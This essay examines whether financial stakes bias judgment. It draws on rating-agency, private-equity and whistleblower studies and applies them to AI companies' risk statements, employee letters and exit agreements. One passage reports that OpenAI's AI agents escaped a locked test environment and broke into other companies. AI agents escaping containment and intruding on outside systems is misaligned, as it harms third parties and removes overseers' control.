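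A rating agency is supposed to use judgment, and its staff may have honestly thought the model was too strict on some deals. Griffin and Tang tested this by comparing the adjustments with the features of each CDO that might have justified them, and with how the CDOs later performed. Those features explained little of the adjustments. The largest adjustments went to the CDOs for which the model had allowed the smallest AAA tranches, as we would expect if staff were aiming for a size that issuers wanted. If the staff had used relevant information that was missing from the model, the CDOs they adjusted most should have held up as well as the others, but those CDOs suffered more severe downgrades. The adjustments were therefore mistaken on average, though a rater who sincerely wanted each deal to work could have made the same mistakes as one who was knowingly pleasing a client.

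Ratings can also be too high even if every rater is honest. Suppose 70% of a CDO deserves an AAA rating, and three agencies make honest errors and arrive at 60%, 70% and 80%. If the issuer can see these figures before hiring an agency, it will pick the one that said 80%. This selection effect is called ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of it in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, where tranches rated by only one agency, especially Standard & Poor's, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008.

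Later evidence makes it unlikely that shopping alone inflated the ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the only cause, tranches with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often, because their issuers had not had to hide a bad rating. The agencies also made larger upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests that they were relaxing their standards to keep the business.

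Unlike these studies, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares a rater that depended on issuers with one that did not. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. While the two agencies had different customers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

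Because the study uses Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark, the increase can't be explained by companies becoming safer. It occurred only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from leniency or the issuer most to gain from a better grade. Paying customers might have given the agency good news it had not heard before, but that would explain the pattern only if the news was concentrated in the same bonds. The study is the best evidence in this section that changing who pays changes the judgment. It doesn't establish which set of ratings was more accurate, and investors aren't neutral either, since a lower rating means they earn more interest on a new bond.

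The ratings studies suggest two problems with letting AI companies choose their own outside evaluators. A company could pick the evaluator whose methods happen to find the least danger, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract could become more lenient. Paying evaluators from an independent fund would help with the second problem, but not with the first if the company still chose them.

### Private equity valuations before a new fund

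Private equity managers estimate the value of their own investments. Their funds use money from pension funds and other large investors to buy companies (buyout funds) or stakes in young companies (venture funds). A fund typically lasts about ten years, and its managers usually try to raise their next one between the third and sixth years. Most of the companies are still unsold by then, so prospective investors must rely partly on the managers' estimates. Managers have a large incentive to impress these investors, because raising future funds contributes about as much to a manager's lifetime income as the carried interest (the manager's share of profits) on the current fund, according to research cited by Barber and Yasuda.

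An estimate leaves room for judgment. A manager who values a company at eight times its annual earnings of $10 million will report a value of $80 million. If he decides that nine times earnings is fairer, he will report $90 million, and an auditor may have no grounds to object to either figure.

Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, studied 875 American funds that began between 1993 and 2009. They ranked each fund against others of the same type from the same year, so a boom that lifted every fund would not affect the ranking. Managers whose current buyout fund was in the top quarter raised a new fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter, compared with 4.5 times for venture funds.

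The average buyout fund's ranking peaked at about the time it was most useful for raising money. Three quarters before fundraising ended, it was 6.9 percentile points above the fund's lifetime average, and it later fell back. The rise was 10.1 points for young, small managers with no past success, but at most 5.3 points for established ones.

A fund's ranking can peak around fundraising without inflated valuations, because a manager might sell his best company for a good price, move up the rankings and only then start asking for money. To separate this timing from inflation, Barber and Yasuda looked at funds that had sold few of their companies, which should show no peak if timing were the whole explanation. Funds run by managers without a reputation still peaked, while those run by established managers did not. After fundraising, the managers without a reputation also reduced their valuations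 more often and by larger amounts.

Barber and Yasuda then calculated the return to a hypothetical investor who bought a share of each fund at its reported value during fundraising and held it until the fund ended. For buyout managers without a reputation, the investor would have got back about 11 cents less per dollar invested than this calculation normally gives. They found no reliable shortfall for venture funds, the kind that invests in AI start-ups, but they found larger and more frequent markdowns there.

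All of this evidence concerns whole funds, and evidence on individual companies is harder to reconcile with inflated valuations. Niklas Hüther studied the separate deals inside 121 American buyout funds, according to Institutional Investor's *Private Equity Managers Are More Honest Than You Think*. In *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (2022), he confirms that fund values peak during fundraising but finds no inflated valuations of individual deals. Instead, managers made good investments early, then rushed to spend their remaining money before raising more, and these later deals did badly. On this account, the prospect of a new fund distorted what managers bought rather than what they reported. An AI company that rushes out a model before a funding round could make the same kind of mistake even if its risk estimates are honest.

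Other company-level research does find inflated valuations. In *Private Equity Valuation Management During Fundraising* (2022), Baik found that managers without a reputation, in a sample of European buyout funds, increased both a company's earnings and the multiple they applied to those earnings while they were fundraising. A paper by Jelic, Zhou and Ahmad, described in GlobeSt's *New research suggests private equity firms more likely to manipulate performance* (2021), found that firms under pressure to raise money may manipulate their numbers whatever their reputation. Researchers therefore disagree about how common inflation is and who does it. It seems most likely among managers who have little reputation to lose and no recent sales to show, but Hüther's results give reason to doubt estimates of its size based on whole funds.

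### Whether investors see through inflated valuations

A manager gains from an inflated valuation only if somebody believes it. *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2016) compared managers who raised another fund with those who failed to, in a sample of 2,071 buyout and venture funds. The unsuccessful managers' funds reported rising returns during what was probably their last attempt to raise money. Those returns then fell below the stock market's as the managers sold their companies and had to replace estimates with actual prices. The successful managers' funds did less well after fundraising than before, but on average still beat the market.

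When a fund's performance later fell, a sign that its valuations had been too high, its managers had been less likely to raise another fund. The difference was about 8 to 12 percentage points, roughly as large as the advantage of being in the top third of funds. Brown and colleagues conclude that investors detect much of the exaggeration and don't reward it. This is plausible because these investors are professionals who research funds carefully. In a survey the paper cites, they spent an average of 16 to 26 days examining each fund before investing, and over 90% calculated past performance themselves.

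The later fall might have other causes. Managers who can't raise a new fund may lose staff, or may have delayed fundraising and then had bad luck with their companies. Managers who are sincerely optimistic about their companies could also value them highly and try to raise money at the same time. To test this last possibility, Brown and colleagues looked at how long each manager had gone without a new fund. The longer a manager had waited, the faster reported values grew relative to the market. This fits the growing pressure to find new money better than honest optimism, which there is no obvious reason to expect would increase with every year of waiting.

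The best-performing managers seem to have understated what their companies were worth. Brown and colleagues suggest that these managers could raise money anyway and didn't want to look like cheats if some of their companies later did badly. This is a sign of deliberate reporting, because wishful thinking should have made the successful managers too optimistic as well. Accounting habits could also explain some of the understatement, since funds often value a company conservatively until they sell it.

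But investors do give unproven valuations some weight. In Barber and Yasuda's data, compared with managers in the bottom quarter, a buyout manager without a reputation was 12.8 times as likely to raise a new fund if his current one was in the top quarter and had sold many companies, and 4.4 times as likely if it was in the top quarter but had sold few. Baik also found that some low-reputation managers who had boosted their companies' results succeeded in raising money. Inflating a valuation may be worth trying for a manager who would otherwise have to close his firm, even if it fails on average, because he has little left to lose.

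Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020) found that a buyout fund's performance at the time of fundraising, which is all an investor can see, is little or no guide to how the manager's next fund will do. Foster and Young's hypothetical fund manager could imitate skill by taking hidden risks. A private equity manager also estimates part of his own track record, which can make his skill even harder to judge.

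Some investors may not want to see through an inflated valuation. In *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity*, Jackson, Ling and Naranjo (2023) found that property fund managers boosted and smoothed their returns more when doing so had a larger effect on the returns their investors reported. The results did not fit the idea that investors punish manipulation, or the idea that it deceives them. An employee who chooses investments for a pension fund also reports to superiors, and steady, flattering returns make her look good too.

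Private equity investors have money at stake and can ask for the underlying figures, yet some of them seem content with flattering ones. If so, there is less reason to hope that expert scrutiny will correct biased estimates of AI risk. The directors and shareholders who read an AI company's safety assessment may be just as expert, but many of them would profit from the model's release.

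## What people with a stake in AI say about the risk

Researchers can use surveys to compare forecasts of human extinction from people with different stakes in AI, though they can't check those forecasts against results as they do with stock analysts' forecasts. If owning shares simply led people to deny the danger, staff at AI companies should give lower estimates of the risk than academics who do similar work.

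### Surveys that report where people work

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. In one version of its main question, it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who answered that version was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

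AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median estimate of the risk was at least 5% both among researchers in industry and among academics. This is evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but only a weak test of whether owning shares has an effect, because "industry" can include people at banks and car makers who own no stake in an AI company. People also tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so two groups can have the same median even if their beliefs differ somewhat.

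Some sceptics refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, which is good evidence that people already worried about AI risk did not produce the result.

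In a smaller survey, industry staff agreed more than academics or AI safety researchers that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, as the denial story predicts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. But at most 18 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain the gap between them and the academics. Industry staff also disagreed slightly more than academics with the statement that safety work often wastes time.

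The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss, though most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship for people interested in AI safety. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about basic AI safety concepts. Their unfamiliarity with the arguments may be a cause of their lack of worry or a result of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Of the first 339 experts, 76 worked in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy experts made similar forecasts of AI's progress and adoption. However, staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited and only 8% of those who replied.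 Murphy and colleagues gave the lab staff's answers more weight to compensate, but weighting cannot show how those who didn't reply would have answered.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's summary does not separate company staff from other experts.

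The table compares estimates of larger catastrophes. The 2022 figures come from a tournament that covered risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI.

| Who answered | Source | Event | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Experts on various risks, 2022 | Longterm Wiki | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
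| Superforecasters, 2022 | Longterm Wiki | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 10% |

Superforecasters, who have no obvious stake in AI, gave lower estimates of the risk than experts did in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. In 2026 the superforecasters also gave the higher estimate for the smaller AI disaster, so the 2022 gap may not mean that experts exaggerate the dangers they study.

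People who choose to spend their time on the subject give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is the closest thing to a survey of nonprofit staff, although some of the 59 may work for AI companies. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median between 40% and 60% on a question similar to AI Impacts'. Most of them presumably had nothing to gain financially from alarm. If choosing to attend an event is associated with a tenfold difference, small gaps between employers are weak evidence of how pay affects judgment.

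In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the five years to late 2030. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. Some of the experts may have had commercial interests in AI, but the researchers argue that collecting answers anonymously limited the influence of those interests. Anonymity may encourage experts to be candid, but it cannot correct any beliefs that a stake in AI has already changed.

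None of these surveys reports separate results for investors or for people who own shares in AI companies. A respondent's employer is a poor proxy for their financial stake, because an early Anthropic engineer may own far more equity than a recent hire, and a professor may own part of a start-up.

### How equal estimates can hide a bias

Shares give AI staff a reason to hope that the technology will be powerful as well as safe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, reports that researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with encouragement from their superiors, while academics were sceptical. Working near the most advanced systems could explain this difference just as well as money could. LEAP's experts thought catastrophe about five times as likely if progress was rapid, so an employee's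 belief in rapid progress can make her shares look valuable and also raise her estimate of the danger.

Suppose an academic and an employee both start with LEAP's figures for the risk of catastrophe, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. The academic thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 4%. The employee thinks there is a 75% chance, so his is 8%. If his shares lead him to halve both risks, to 1% and 5%, his overall estimate falls to 4%, and he and the academic would appear to agree in a survey.

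To detect this bias, researchers would have to ask people how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability, then compare shareholders' answers with other people's. The LEAP survey already includes that question.

People can be optimistic about AI and still be concerned about its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts also thought a deadly or very costly AI accident was more likely than the public did.

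### Leaders who state high risks

Company leaders do not seem to deny the risk in their public statements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk of 10–25% by Dario Amodei, 20% by the academic Yoshua Bengio, and 10–20% by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Amodei has a stake worth more than $20 billion, yet his estimate is close to Bengio's and Hinton's. The most extreme estimates are more than 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

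These figures are hard to compare because many people give no deadline and mean different things by catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

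Hubinger acknowledged the danger only weeks before Anthropic went public, so holding shares does not always stop people from admitting it. Shares could still lead people to understate the danger, since nobody knows what Hubinger or Amodei would say if they had none.

### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that once AI automates AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that progress. The signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). There were more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026,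 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 at a later count (Willison, 2026).

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes estimates, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff signed the letter at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Anthropic had the highest rate of the three, even though its employees' equity was worth about $44 million each on average by the time the company went public. This is evidence against the view that larger stakes simply produce more denial.

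But Anthropic recruited many of its early staff from the AI safety community, so they may have been worried about the risk before they owned any shares. Its chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, which probably made signing safer for junior staff. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers across all companies withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have expected signing to harm them.

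Geoff Penington, a signer at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder, even though his employer profits from such improvements.

The letter required its signers to give up very little. It called for the ability to slow down later but did not propose slowing down now, and it did not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, accused it of "softpedaling". He thought the phrase "emerging risks" let ordinary readers think of security breaches when some signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

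A signature is therefore good evidence that someone worries about losing control of AI, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. We can infer even less about the 96% or so of staff at the three companies who did not sign, since they may have disagreed with the proposal, worried about their jobs or never read it.

### Whether they act on it

Leaders who say AI poses a high risk keep building it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have mentioned a roughly 10–25% chance of catastrophe while their companies continue to develop AI at full speed. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about two weeks in mid-2026, both companies published warnings about the pace of AI, released stronger models and filed confidentially to go public.

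We cannot tell whether AI leaders believe their own warnings from the fact that they continue to build AI. Someone who sincerely believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe may carry on if she thinks a rival would raise it to 25%, but someone who privately believes the chance is 1% and says 20% for effect would also carry on.

According to insiders, many staff at the leading AI companies do not share their leaders' fear of extinction. They care about their pay, their colleagues and their families, and have no strong views about where the technology is heading, much as a programmer at a bank may have no opinion about the next financial crisis.

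Pay may not have caused this indifference. OpenAI has grown so fast that many of its staff arrived recently from other technology companies and brought those companies' habits. Some people who fear extinction refuse to work there, and others have left because they felt sidelined. This selection effect could produce a relaxed workforce even if owning shares changed nobody's mind. The relaxed staff still affect what the company does, because a leader who wanted to stop would need their cooperation, and they would lose money by cooperating.

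Costly actions are better evidence of belief than statements. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he and Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI decided to delay its share offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

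The pause in training was a sacrifice, but it came after a breach that had already harmed other businesses. A company that cared only about its share price might have done the same to avoid lawsuits and further embarrassment. The delayed offering made OpenAI's staff wait longer to sell their shares on the open market, but it is harder to interpret because companies also delay offerings for commercial reasons. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so neither decision cost him as much as it may have cost his employees.

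### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus warns potential investors of existential risks to society, which few companies have ever done. But the warning is about advanced AI in general and does not identify Anthropic's own models as a possible cause.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI do what people intend as mostly routine. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company.

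Mowshowitz thinks the danger is very high, so he might find any calm description too mild. The contrast with Anthropic's other statements is harder to dismiss. In July its chief executive signed a letter warning that automated AI research could get out of control. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents this automation as the core of the business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. It also says that Anthropic will not slow down alone. This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, which asked only for the means to slow the whole industry if necessary. But the prospectus presents the automation mainly as something Anthropic must achieve, rather than mainly as a danger, as the letter does.

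The law also affects the wording. American investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important risk, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, whether or not the managers worry about it. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the managers believe it. Because no investors would be alive to sue after human extinction, the threat of lawsuits gives the company less reason to describe that risk in detail.

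### Reasons to exaggerate

Some people read the warnings as advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or "fear marketing" for the coming share offering.

Mowshowitz found the fear toned down in the prospectus, where we would expect plenty of it if it sold shares. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence also seems unlikely to attract investors. Prominent AI researchers had been giving similar estimates for years before the offering. This is fairly good evidence that the fear did not begin as a way to sell shares. The company could still tolerate alarming statements because they impress customers or recruits.

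Warnings can also support rules that protect established companies. Willison describes a dispute in July 2026 over open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting them. In the company's statement, Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's output. Distillation may well spread dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. It also lets competitors copy Anthropic's work cheaply, so the policy would benefit the company whether or not the warning is right. A ban on open-weights models would have helped the company more, but Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated one.

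Nonprofits have incentives too. A group that works to prevent extinction would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped believing in the danger, and its staff would lose standing. The staff would be less likely to lose their livelihoods, because their skills are in demand elsewhere.

Critics have accused AI Impacts of designing its survey to please funders who fear AI. AI Impacts answers that funding for such work was easy to find, and that it spent much of its funding on paying people to take part, which reduces bias. The first point is not very reassuring, since researchers can lean towards a funder's view even when they don't need that funder's money. The median risk estimate of 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject is a stronger defence, because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

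Who funds a survey does not always predict its results. LEAP had support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, yet its median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the AI companies did.

### When an incentive can explain any answer

Explanations based on self-interest can account for almost any statement about the risk. An AI employee who says the risk is low can be accused of being swayed by her shares, and if she says it is high, of advertising. A safety researcher's high estimate can be attributed to wanting donations, and a low one to hoping for a job at an AI company. Each explanation might be right in a particular case, but because there is one for either answer, they give us no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

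Suppose a company that warns about AI risk is equally likely to be sincere or to be using the warnings as marketing. If it would warn the public 80% of the time in either case, hearing a warning leaves the odds at 50–50. A warning is informative only if sincere and insincere companies would give it at different rates. For example, suppose a customer is about to cancel a contract over the warning, and a sincere company would repeat it to that customer 60% of the time, but an insincere one only 10% of the time. If the company repeats it, the chance that it is sincere rises to about 86%.

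If owning shares lowers people's estimates of the risk, the estimates should fall after people receive shares and perhaps rise again after they sell. If people exaggerate the risk for an audience, they should give lower figures in private. The surveys so far have made neither comparison. Anthropic's staff will become free to sell large amounts of stock over the next year. A survey could test the first prediction by asking the same people before and after they sell.

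### What people do with their own money

Private financial decisions might show what AI staff believe, as house purchases did for the mortgage bankers. No comparable study of AI staff seems to exist. Stories about individuals who have stopped saving for retirement would not be a substitute, because people who continue to save have no reason to announce it.

Retirement saving would be a poor test in any case. Suppose a 35-year-old researcher believes there is a 10% chance of extinction in each decade, close to Hubinger's estimate for the next one. That implies a 73% chance of no extinction before she turns 65. If she saves $1,000 at a return of 5% a year above inflation, it will grow to about $4,300 by then. Weighted by the 73% chance, that is worth about $3,150 to her, equivalent to a return of 3.9% a year. She might save a little less, but she has no reason to stop.

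The result changes only for people who think extinction is very likely. At a 50% chance of extinction per decade, her expected $4,300 shrinks to about $540, and she would do better to spend the $1,000 now. Even if she did, an observer could not be sure that she feared extinction, since she might have stopped saving because she expects AI to make everyone rich.

Share sales are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's co-founders sold stock in the offering, perhaps because they feared a catastrophe, feared that the price would fall or wanted to buy a house. Keeping the rest does not show that they feel safe either, because large sales by founders would alarm other investors, and they may be holding shares to give more to charity later.

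Outsiders will soon be able to see whether Anthropic's leaders sell shares faster after alarming test results, because American law requires the directors and senior officers of public companies to report their share trades within two business days. Most of the people who run the tests are ordinary employees, who do not have to file these reports.

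## Employees who resigned or spoke out

An AI employee who resigns in protest or criticises her company can lose most of what she owns, while she loses nothing by answering a survey. The sacrifices people make to speak out should therefore reveal more about their beliefs than their words alone. Researchers have studied such choices most closely in cases of corporate fraud, where the truth often came out later.

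### Stock options and silence

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether equity keeps ordinary employees quiet. According to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, they compared 663 American firms whose shareholders accused them of misreporting their accounts, in 784 cases from 1996 to 2011, with firms that faced no such accusation.

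During the alleged misreporting, the accused firms' option grants to ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of their outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at the other firms. The accused firms also granted more options in those years than in their own years without violations. Fortune (2017) reports the increase as 14%. Among the accused firms, grants averaged 2.44% where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37% where one did.

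Options are especially sensitive to bad news. Suppose an employee can buy a share for $50 when the market price is $60, so she would make $10 by using her option today. If a colleague then exposes a fraud and the price falls by 20%, to $48, a shareholder loses a fifth of her money, but the employee loses the whole $10. Anthropic's staff are less exposed in this way because they can buy shares at an average of $2.91. A 20% fall from the early December price would cost the researcher with 100,000 options $2.4 million, which is about a fifth of their value and close to the proportion a shareholder would lose.

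In a published discussion of the study, Richard Sloan calls its evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial. One alternative explanation is that a firm running short of cash might both exaggerate its profits and pay its staff in options. Comparing the firm with itself in other years does not rule this out, because the shortage and the misreporting could begin together. Firms with a whistleblower may also have had unhappier staff, or frauds that more people could see. Options and silence are correlated in these data, but we can't be sure that managers granted the options to keep staff quiet, or that the options had that effect.

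Equity could also make employees more willing to speak up, because a fraud stopped early does less damage to the company than one that grows for years. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument, but cites Call and colleagues' study and work by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) on unrestricted stock as evidence against it. Shares likewise give an AI researcher a reason to fix a dangerous model before it causes a disaster, and a reason not to tell anyone outside the company about it.

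### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) uses about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first exposed them. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7%. Shareholders exposed only 3%, although they had the most obvious financial interest in honest accounts. Most shareholders had no inside information, whereas employees come across evidence of fraud in their work.

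Employees exposed only 27 of the frauds, so the percentages for this group are rough. Ten of the 27 hid their identity. Of the other 17, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

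Whistleblowers also found it hard to make money from what they knew. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting against its shares but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He then gave information to a professional short seller, who did not pay him, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay him. A lawyer suing the company gave him a small consulting contract.

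Fraud against the government is the exception, because under the False Claims Act a person who reveals it can collect 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer, but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that neither tighter regulation nor flatter hierarchies explained the gap. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, so the prospect of an award does not seem to have led to many false accusations.

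Job protection seemed to achieve much less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder for companies to fire employees who reported accounting fraud, but the share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence that protection is useless, because the samples are small and the same law gave auditors stronger reasons to find fraud first. But Dyck and colleagues plausibly explain that a whistleblower who keeps her job may still lose her friends at work and her chance of promotion, and that the job disappears if the fraud bankrupts the company.

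### Cash awards for whistleblowers

Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so a better test of whistleblower awards would vary only their size. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came close to this by studying three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States but not in others. They had data on more than 5,000 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012.

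Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits after the decisions. The government spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. This suggests that the extra money did not mainly attract opportunists, since the government should have dismissed more of their cases quickly. Employees were also no less likely to report a problem inside the company first.

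Dey and colleagues agree with Dyck and colleagues that retaliation is common. Only 21% of the employees who sued said that their firm had not retaliated. But they found less lasting financial damage than the earlier study suggests. One, five and ten years after filing, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues who had not sued, a loss of at most about $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to replace that loss for 21 years.

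Dey and colleagues measured income by the median for the neighbourhood where each person lived, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is an average over cases with very different outcomes, and many whistleblowers get far less.

For an AI researcher with $12 million in shares, a whistleblower award of $140,000 would replace about 1% of her stake. She might not qualify for one, because the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from past fraud, and a warning about a future catastrophe doesn't lead to any recovery.

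### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that it banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

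Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, had refused to sign. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work give him some money or recognition, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Asked to clarify, he confirmed that his family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he took on no new obligations when he left.

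He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, and the thought of media attention scared him a little.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month. He invited former employees who had signed an old agreement to contact him if it worried them. A LessWrong user pointed out that this offer did not mention people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo.

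OpenAI then wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. It said it would remove such clauses from its standard exit agreement.

Kokotajlo therefore kept both his vested equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million and credits media coverage, rather than the law, for the company's retreat. If that figure and his own estimate are about right, his family would have had roughly $350,000 left without the equity.

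OpenAI's statement that it had never taken away vested equity may well be true, but the threat could have worked without being carried out, because employees deciding whether to sign couldn't know that OpenAI would back down. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

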